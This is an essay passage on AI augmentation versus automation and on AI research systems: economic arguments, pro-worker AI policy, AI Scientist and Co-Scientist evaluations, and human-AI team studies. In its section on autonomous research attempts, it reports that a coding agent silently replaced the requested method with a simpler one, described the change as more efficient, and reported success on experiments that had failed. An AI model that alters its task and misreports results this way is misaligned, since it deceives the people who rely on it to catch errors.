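Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and policymakers each have their own reasons to neglect augmentation, even if it is worth more. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person's performance proves that the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine into one step of a process and measure the savings, whereas a new product requires them to reorganise the business and find customers. Policymakers have taxed work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and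 20% on long-term capital gains, although the two had been equal after the reform of 1986.

Employers have a further reason to underinvest in people. A company pays to train its staff, but a competitor can then hire them and benefit from the training. When a company dismisses workers, most of the harm falls on others, and it can include addiction and crime in the places where those workers live. Augmentation therefore has benefits that no firm captures, so a firm that considers only its own profits will invest too little in it.

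### Taxes, tests and pro-worker AI

Brynjolfsson proposed taxing labour income no more heavily than capital income, or even more lightly, and subsidising training. He admitted that this contradicts a classic result in economics, that capital should be taxed less than labour. He did not want to slow technology down, and he preferred broad incentives to rules about particular machines because no official can determine in advance which inventions will augment people and which will replace them.

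Brynjolfsson's other proposal was to change the tests that developers try to pass. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive a joint score. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains, such a test specifies who the person is, what the person and the system can see and do, and how to score the result. The score of a team that uses model *i* is

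*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone.

Suppose model A scores 80 alone and 82 with a person, while model B scores 70 alone and 90 with a person. An ordinary ranking puts A first, whereas a centaur evaluation, which scores the person and the model together, puts B first. But a joint score can still reward replacement, because a model C that scored 95 with or without a person would beat both. The Stanford project also recommends reporting the gain from each extra minute of human time, and only this figure would show that the person adds nothing to C's score. An employer who saw that the gain was zero would have a good reason to drop the person. The tests can therefore steer developers towards augmentation only while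 people can still improve the result.

Some evidence suggests that the ability to do a job differs from the ability to help with it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had language models either complete seven realistic work tasks or write guidance for a weaker model that then completed them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the task was not the best at helping. The guidance often failed to help, and on three tasks the weaker model did better without it than with guidance from any of the assistants. Because the model receiving help was not a person and other models judged the output, the experiment is only weak evidence of how well people would use such help. Tests with people cost more and are harder to repeat, which is one reason they are rare.

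Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson went further in 2026 and tried to define the kind of AI that governments should encourage. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they sort technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Uncertain, because extra output may lower prices |
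| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen sensor that lets a technician do what once took a laboratory and a doctor | Rises for newcomers but may fall for the existing experts |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians must learn to install | Rises |

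Only creating new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. "Labour-augmenting" is narrower here than "augmentation" and covers only tools that make people better at tasks they already do. Such a tool can lower workers' pay if it makes what they produce cheap enough.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first instructs an untrained person step by step, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but also lets beginners do work that only veterans could do before. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job that hardly anyone has yet. Only the third leaves no existing workers worse off, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such cases are unusual.

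They list nine policy directions. Some would use the government's power as a customer, since public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Others would equalise taxes on labour and equipment, give workers a voice in how employers use AI, enforce competition law, and protect people whose expertise companies collect to train AI. The proposals also include research grants for systems that work well with people.

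### Objections to steering

The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, thinks economists should start from a specific market failure, as they did with pollution, a cost missing from the price of fossil fuels. He finds no clear link between such a failure and most of the nine policies. He also doubts that anyone can predict what a technology will do. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a classroom assistant that might lead schools to hire more teachers, but Gans points out that it might equally let less skilled people teach.

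Unlike markets, planners may also fund whichever developers lobby best, and they can keep funding a failure long after a private investor would have stopped. Acemoglu and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest prize competitions, but they wonder whether the collapse of many publicly funded firms would be politically acceptable in the United States.

The objection is strong against programmes that pick technologies but much weaker against equal taxes. A government can stop taxing a worker at five times the rate of a machine without knowing whether an invention will augment anyone. Gans's complaint that the policies lack a cause is least fair to equal taxes, because the unequal rates are a specific failure that equal taxes would remove.

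The effect of a tool also depends on how people use it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology. The assistant's designers want to support the workers' independence, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the same software to control workers. An AI assistant can also eventually help a company replace the experts who use it, because the company can record how they correct it and use the recordings to train a system that works without them.

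Technology that augments one worker can also replace another. When apps began giving directions to anyone with a car, millions of people became able to work as drivers. Between 2000 and 2018, the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average to 55%. Gans compares technology that levels expertise with universal schooling, which ended the premium once earned by the few who could read, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers. He sees a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI, because expanding people's abilities makes those abilities less scarce, and scarcity is part of what makes expertise valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues can answer that new tasks create demand for expertise that nobody yet has. This applies to the spacecraft mechanics, but to few of the tools that companies sell.

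All these economists assume that people will keep an advantage in some valuable tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues think general human-level AI is distant, while others claim that technologies that replace people will inevitably dominate in the long run. If machines did every new task better and more cheaply from the start, the reinstatement effect would disappear, and equal taxes would not restore it.

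### From labour markets to laboratories

The model changes when the product is knowledge. A new theorem or a newly discovered cause of disease is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it's hard to exclude anyone from it once it is published. Those who benefit far outnumber the scientists who produce it, so a policy that kept scientists' expertise scarce and valuable might help scientists but harm patients. The case for sharing income more widely is central for electricians and drivers but weak for scientists, who are a small and mostly well-educated profession.

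The model's productivity effect also works differently in science. When a factory's costs fall, it can sell more and may need more workers for the remaining tasks. Much of the demand for scientists comes from research budgets, so the effect depends on a political decision. A government may respond to cheaper discoveries by funding more of them or by cutting the budget.

The story of Daedalus fits research particularly badly. His machines replaced people but made only what the Greeks already had, whereas a machine that replaces an inventor also creates something new. If an autonomous system discovers a better antibiotic, the public gets the kind of new product that Brynjolfsson associates with augmentation, even though no scientist took part.

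Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a system working alone must be almost free of errors, whereas an assistant can make many and still be useful, because an expert will catch them. This is a good reason to keep biologists involved, since their tests are slow, but a poor one in mathematics, where automatic checking lets even an unreliable system work alone.

Research can also do harm that individual laboratories ignore, and some of it resembles the harm in the economic argument. A laboratory that automates the work of its doctoral students saves money, but other institutions lose the scientists whom that work would have trained. Augmentation can also do hidden harm. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study in which research done with AI produced three times as many papers while the diversity of topics fell by 5%. Each scientist gains from publishing more, but science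 as a whole loses variety. A funder that simply favoured augmentation over substitution would miss this problem.

Brynjolfsson's account of why technologists prefer automation seems to hold in science. Emami and colleagues reviewed AI systems for research and found that most leave people only to set the goals and check the work. They blame incentives that favour research on autonomy, as well as the cost of studies with human participants. The field has evidence on how human-AI teams perform, but developers do not have to collect such evidence to publish.

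It is less clear whether AI creates new tasks for scientists. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that AI in science mostly augments people, since they still have to test and interpret its predictions. The researchers expected biologists who used AlphaFold to need more help from computer scientists, but such collaborations increased by only 0.48%, and collaboration with other fields did not measurably change. This is one narrow kind of new work, but the result suggests that a tool that augments people may not create much demand for them.

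Public funding gives governments a more direct way to steer science than changing the tax code. A research agency can pay for systems that explain their results to scientists, or require that students take part in a project. But public funding has limited reach. Until very recently, the US government funded about a fifth of the country's research and development, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. It spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. The share of new American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020.

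Of the arguments in the economic case, the one about bargaining power applies best to science. Scientists have influenced what gets studied partly because nobody could do the research without them. If a company owns a system that can do the research without scientists, it no longer has to persuade them that a question is worth asking. A public agency can still attach conditions to its grants, including a duty to publish the results, but those conditions do not bind a company that pays for its own research.

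## 2023 to 2026: AI scientists, AI co-scientists and how they compare

When the economists made their case, no system could do a scientist's whole job. Developers began trying to build one around 2023, once language models could write working code and plan several steps ahead. An early attempt, Coscientist, connected GPT-4, a language model, to scientific literature, software for running code, and laboratory machines. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a test of Coscientist on six tasks, including tuning a common reaction for joining organic molecules, and calls the system semi-autonomous.

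Two later designs have dominated the debate. In August 2024, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI Scientist, which it intended to do research by itself. In February 2025, Google announced its Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to the 2023 system and which Google intended to help researchers.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, where every experiment can run on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into four phases. The system begins with a field a user has chosen and builds a collection of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. It scores the ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, then searches a database of papers and discards any idea that closely resembles published work.

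In the second phase, the system runs the experiments. One version modifies code that people supply. The other writes its own code and explores many variants at once. It marks variants that crash or produce unclear graphs, repairs some and refines others. It first gets a prototype to work, then adjusts the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes components one at a time to see what each contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant as the starting point for the next.

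The system then turns its notes and graphs into a conference-style paper, and an automated reviewer scores it. The reviewer writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which announced the system, put the cost at about $15 a paper.

Lu and colleagues report that the automated reviewer performs as well as human reviewers. They measure this by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it scored 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But the automated reviewer was more lenient. It rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted and accepted 52% of those that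 the conference had rejected. The corresponding figures for human reviewers were 52% and 17%. Such a lenient reviewer would offer little protection against large numbers of weak papers produced at $15 each.

With the organisers' consent, the developers also submitted three papers to human reviewers at a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions but not which ones. Only one of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers judged that none of their papers met the main conference's standard.

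Nobody edited the papers, but people filtered the system's output at every stage and chose the three to submit. Lu and colleagues say that this only saved money, because the system would otherwise have produced the same papers along with many others. The text would have been the same, but somebody would still have had to find the good papers among the rest, and deciding which results deserve attention is part of research.

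In 2025 Joeran Beel and colleagues reported less favourable results from an outside test of the 2024 version. Coding errors had stopped 42% of its experiments, and it had labelled established techniques as new. Such figures date quickly as language models improve. Lu and colleagues found that newer models produced better papers in the same system, at least according to the automated reviewer.

### The AI co-scientist

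A researcher using Google's system states a goal in ordinary language, adds any constraints, and can attach papers or suggest hypotheses. A supervisor program divides the work among six kinds of agent, all of them copies of Google's Gemini model with different instructions. The generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. The reflection agent checks them for errors and novelty, and the proximity agent groups similar ones to avoid duplication. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, and the evolution agent rewrites the top-ranked ones, for example by combining or simplifying them. The meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms, passes them to the other agents and eventually writes an overview for the researcher.

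The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected chance that the first wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.

Across 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues found that the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent longer on a problem. But a language model judges the comparisons behind these ratings, so this shows only that the system rates its later hypotheses above its earlier ones. For 11 goals, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

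The laboratory results are stronger evidence. Besides the single leukaemia drugs, the system proposed seven drug combinations. In one line of leukaemia cells, five of them worked better than expected from the effects of the separate drugs, and three did so in another line. In a study of liver scarring, experts picked three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

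Another group of researchers asked the system how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which they had already worked out but not published. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. The match is impressive, although the researchers had already found a question that had an answer.

The success of three out of five leukaemia drugs is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the oncologists' own choices would have worked. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably narrow conclusion, that the system generated candidates that were supported by laboratory tests in settings guided by experts.

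People acted at different points in the two systems' main tests.

| Step | AI Scientist, workshop papers | Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People supplied the workshop's theme | People chose the disease and the list of drugs |
| Proposing ideas | The system | The system |
| Choosing among them | The system, with people filtering its output | Oncologists, from the system's ranking |
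| Running experiments | The system, on computers | People, in a laboratory |
| Judging the results | The automated reviewer, then the developers and the workshop's reviewers | People |

When *Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026, both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop (Nature Asia, 2026). Yet Gottweis and colleagues also write that connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories could eventually create "a closed-loop, autonomous system". By August, Schmidgall and colleagues had connected it to a semi-automated reactor (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026). Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials, and the reactor produced a layered material that resembled them. A co-scientist can become more autonomous step by step, much as Karnofsky had expected tools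 to.

### AI ideas before and after testing

Both designs depend on a language model's ability to produce good ideas. In a blind comparison, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University found that experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then examined what happened when people carried the ideas out (*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 2025).

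They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

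| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, and the AI ideas lost their lead. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

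Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs, whereas reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. The AI was also worse at judging what was feasible. Six of its ideas called for evaluation by human participants, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding these six ideas did not change the conclusion.

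The study tested a 2024 model on one kind of problem, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. Its evidence about reviewers is less likely to become outdated. Experts' scores for a proposal mostly correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished work, so when AI proposes many ideas and people choose a few to test, they may choose badly. One response is to let the model learn from results. ICML's *Beyond Autonomy*, the abstract of a talk about this work, describes a system that carries out ideas automatically and uses the outcomes to improve later ones.

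### Four attempts at autonomous research

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to automate the whole research process with as little supporting software as possible. Their six agents, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, decided on revisions and outlined a paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Trehan and Chopra started from more than 135 published papers and narrowed the ideas to four after asking the source papers' authors whether each idea was good and feasible.

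Three of the four projects failed. One, on coordination between AI agents, broke down during the experiments. Two others, on models that learn to predict their surroundings, failed during evaluation of the results. The fourth explained why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules can fail on models with stronger safety training. Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 chosen from 254 submissions.

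Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring faults. In one project, the coding agent had to combine two existing methods. When it ran into time limits with 1% of the training complete, it substituted a simpler standard method and called the change more efficient. The project continued but no longer tested the original idea. The agent also defaulted to patterns from its own training despite explicit instructions, for example by installing an old software library when told to search for the latest version. It lost track of settings it had chosen earlier and reported success when experiments had obviously failed. They also found that the models lacked enough knowledge of the specialised fields and had poor judgement about which experiments were worth running.

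People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They usually decided when to end a failing experiment, and they twice helped edit the successful paper, the second time to tone down its claims.

Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, and many human projects fail too. The study is more useful as a record of how things went wrong. Several of the faults involve memory and persistence on long tasks, weaknesses that better models can remove. For instance, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents were completing a growing share of its research tasks unaided. False reports of success are more serious while they persist, because they mislead the person who is supposed to catch the other errors.

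### People and AI in teams

Earlier research on teams of people and AI mostly used narrower tasks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. If *H* is the person's score alone, *A* the AI's score alone and *T* the team's score, they asked whether

*T* > max(*H*, *A*).

On average it was not. Teams usually did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

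The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who know more than the AI can tell when to ignore it, while people who know less overrule it when it is right. Teams also did relatively better when they created something than when they made a decision. If the pattern applies to research, then as AI improves, adding a person will lower the score on more scientific tasks, unless people learn when to defer to the AI.

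Later studies have looked at more open-ended work. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had 35 student teams write one-page research proposals on machine learning and language, some with AI and others only with people. Each team revised its proposal a week later, for a total of 70 proposals. Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals an average of 0.04 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40). Revision raised scores by 0.18 points, and the gain did not differ significantly between the two groups.

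Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that AI gave no significant advantage, but it may still have made a difference. The interval includes a gain of 0.40, more than twice the effect of revision. The two groups also worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between questions could have hidden an effect of AI or produced a false one.

The researchers also had language models judge the proposals. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted ones 0.18 points higher overall, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a bias towards AI-assisted work. The evidence for bias is weaker than that figure suggests, because the gap in GPT-4.1's scores was 0.14 points larger than the gap in the human reviewers' scores, and the interval for that difference (−0.10 to 0.39) includes zero.

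Even a small bias would matter in systems that use AI to judge AI-generated work. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that revises its papers after simulated peer review. It does this for at most two rounds and stops early if the review score reaches 8. Revising a paper to satisfy such a reviewer may raise its score more than its quality. According to earlier work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do.

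Averages also hide differences between the people. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, recruited 93 American workers, matched them to professional tasks in their own occupations and paired them with different AI agents. The workers completed 386 sessions, and two AI judges graded each result out of 100. To separate the contributions, Shao and colleagues assumed that

*y* = *s*ₐ + *s*ₕ + *ε*,

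where *y* is the grade, *s*ₐ the agent's skill at collaboration, *s*ₕ the worker's, and *ε* random variation. If the same worker does better with one agent than with another, the model attributes the difference to the agents. If a worker does well with every agent, it attributes the success to the worker.

Shao and colleagues also had three of the agents do the tasks alone.

| Agent | Rating when working with people | Score when working alone |
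|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The two columns use different scales, but the order of the agents is exactly reversed. The scores for working alone are close together, so the complete reversal may be partly due to chance. The comparison between Claude Code and Codex is firmer, because Codex also did better in three public tests of agents working alone. A fourth agent, Claude Cowork, used the same model as Claude Code with a graphical interface and received the highest rating, 76.7. Both a model's ability and the way people interact with it can therefore matter. This supports Haupt and Brynjolfsson's call for tests that score a person and an AI system together.

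The quarter of workers with the highest ratings beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while the lowest quarter did so in 27%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Shao and colleagues based the ratings on the same sessions. Still, they suggest that the performance of "human plus AI" varies too much between workers for a laboratory to compare it with AI alone using a single figure.

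The researchers assigned tasks from fields such as law and consulting, whereas scientists usually choose their own problems. *Kolab* (2026), a later benchmark, records professionals working with agents on problems they define themselves, which is closer to scientific research.

### The argument that AI scientists need a different design

Many of these experiments leave open whether the next model will do better. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that in the natural sciences it will not, because the main obstacles come from how developers train and use the systems. They accept that AI is already useful as a co-scientist, and they exempt mathematics because proofs are quick to check.

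Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that would carry charged atoms through a safer kind of battery. A model can search for materials that conduct well, but a good conductor may be impossible to manufacture or react with the rest of the battery. Scientists have to decide which obstacle matters most. Bisht and colleagues think that AI pushes them towards whatever is easy to measure and has plenty of data. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary known for relying on statistics during the Vietnam War.

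The second obstacle is that published papers leave out most failures and much practical knowledge. Several laboratories may have tried a promising electrolyte and given up without publishing, so a model trained on published papers would have no record of the failures. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on records of failed chemical reactions, and its choices of new reaction conditions succeeded more often than those of experienced chemists. This result shows the value of such records and suggests that developers could overcome the obstacle by collecting them, as Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend.

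Their third point is that models' suggestions become less varied when people rate their answers during training, because raters tend to reward familiar ideas. To test for this, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four developers for new hypotheses extending each of about 100 papers in materials science and biology. On a similarity scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning, hypotheses for the materials papers averaged 0.64 between models from different developers and 0.72 between repeated answers from the same model. Ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and using ten different models raised this to only 3.6.

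A laboratory that consults several models therefore gets less variety than it might expect. But the experiment does not show that training on human ratings is the cause, since the models also learn from much the same literature. It also does not show that scientists would produce more varied ideas. Ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might also converge on three or four ideas.

The last obstacle is learning from experiments. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The choice of underlying model explained far more of the variation in success than the software around it did. This is a good argument against relying on extra agents and memory to fix the problem, but if anything it suggests that better models would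 help.

Bisht and colleagues anticipate the objection that human scientists are biased too. They answer that replication, criticism and reputation help correct individual scientists' errors, whereas consulting more AI systems corrects little if they all reason alike. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which substantial collaboration between people and AI produced the best scientific work, and quality declined under full automation.

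In autumn 2026, AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics, in some cases by overturning what most specialists believed. The thesis excludes mathematics, so these results do not refute it, but they weaken two of the reasons for it. These systems had also learned from published work and human ratings, yet this did not confine them to conventional answers when their answers could be checked quickly. That supports Zitnik's explanation that testing is what slows the natural sciences down.

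The thesis held up better in the laboratory. The Chalmers yeast system still needed people to set its boundaries. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes another group of agents that worked with physical instruments in a narrow field. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, published that September, concludes that such laboratories cannot yet work as a general scientist unattended, because people set the goal and the tools.

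But Bisht and colleagues went too far in saying that current agents have no way to use physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. The yeast system had one, and Adam had a simpler one in 2009. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), a single language model designed experiments, compared theories and revised them.

Their definition also makes the thesis hard to refute, because they count a system as a co-scientist if people retain at least one of four roles: specifying the problem, operating instruments, carrying out experiments or interpreting results. A system that did everything after a person named a disease would still qualify. Better tests are being developed. *TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026) simulates real laboratories so that agents can request new experiments and receive realistic readings. In one case,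 a protein signal that seemed to come from cells came from soap in the surrounding solution. Bisht and colleagues say published papers rarely teach this kind of practical surprise.

### Effects that better models would not remove

Even a model that never made a mistake would change the people who used it. In a 2026 experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

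The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to supervise an AI system. People who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with. The quiz came immediately after a short task, and the experiment did not measure what people remember months later or how using an assistant affects experienced scientists.

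People learned less because they practised less, not because the assistant made mistakes, and a more reliable assistant would give them even less reason to practise. This is a serious problem for human-led research. People discovered Robin's exaggerated result because they could do the analysis themselves, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that teams gain most when the person knows something the AI does not. A laboratory could have students do some analyses unaided, though this would slow the work.

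AI also affects what scientists choose to study. Emami and colleagues report that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, but that there is 5% less variety in the topics studied. These figures match a study of 41.3 million papers that Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in 2026. According to Bisht and colleagues, the study also found that scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as others, and that adopting AI reduced scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22%.

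The difference in output partly reflects who uses AI, since productive and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first, so it does not mean that AI triples anyone's output. The proposed explanation for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists move to those areas and neglect others. Much of this narrowing could be temporary, because better models might need less data and open up neglected subjects. The study also covers many older forms of machine learning, which depended more on large datasets than today's language models do.

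Some narrowing could persist even with a perfect model. Suppose ten laboratories use it to choose an electrolyte to test, and it correctly gives one material a 30% chance of working and another 25%. Each laboratory does best by testing the first. Science as a whole would do better if some tested the second, because ten teams working on the same material will mostly succeed or fail together. Polanyi's scientists avoided this by watching one another and choosing work that suited their different abilities. Laboratories that rely on the same model would need some other way to spread out, such as a funder that pays for less popular options or a model designed to give them different advice.

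People's preferences about AI may also change more slowly than its abilities. Shao and colleagues surveyed 76 of their workers before and after the sessions. Afterwards, the workers believed agents could handle their usual tasks with significantly more autonomy than they had thought, but the amount of autonomy they wanted agents to have did not change significantly.

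## October 2025: the claim that full automation is inevitable

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of the San Francisco company Mechanize, argued that AI able to replace human workers completely will arrive whatever anyone decides. If they are right, workers' preferences about AI agents' autonomy will make little difference in the end.

Mechanize's stated aim is to fully automate the economy, and the essay ends with an invitation to join the company and help. The company's founders therefore gain if talented people believe them, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. They write about work in general, but research is central to their hopes because they expect an unprecedented age of invention once AI has taken over the industries that support innovation.

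### The argument in five steps

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon invents the next technology, and often several people do so independently.
2. Societies with no contact arrive at similar technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. People can give up a technology when a substitute works nearly as well. They cannot give up one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
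4. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that assists them, because its output does not depend on how many people are available.
5. Somebody will therefore build AI that replaces workers, and everyone else can only hasten it or wait.

Barnett and colleagues cite aluminium smelting as an example of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same method. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Language models seem to fit the pattern. By the founders' estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

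Their example of convergence is the Spaniards and Aztecs, who met in 1519. The two peoples had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

The evidence for the third step is a series of failed restrictions. Governments could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years. Human cloning counts against this argument, because governments have so far prevented it. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so countries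 have lost little so far by abstaining.

They concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and that in the short run AI will mostly assist people because it cannot yet do whole jobs. They use "inevitable" to mean "sooner or later".

They also argue, in a separate section, that full automation is desirable, though this doesn't support their claim that it is inevitable, or the reverse. They expect it to bring material abundance, cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and relief from chronic pain, and they want these benefits as early as possible.

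The history of invention supports the essay's conclusion less than its prominence suggests. Even if the examples of aluminium and the telephone prove that discoveries are inevitable once their prerequisites exist, it follows only that somebody will find out how to automate research. Whether laboratories then hand their work over to machines depends on how large the advantage is and whether anyone can refuse it.

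Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, the founders' main example of a technology nobody could refuse, but they had a good deal of success in limiting the weapons' spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. Similarly, a few companies could own autonomous AI scientists without every laboratory coming to rely on them, though limiting their spread would be harder because software is much easier to copy than a uranium plant.

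### How much time people cost

Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to explain the advantage of replacing human workers. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a person clean faster, but every room still needs a person. If a robot can do the whole job, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present.

They give no figures, but a formula from computing makes the point exact. It is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If people do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *a* times as fast as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

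1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*).

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over 90 days of the work and does it 100 times as fast, in 0.9 days. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.9 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed ten times while people do their part. If AI did all the work at 100 times human speed, the project would take one day.

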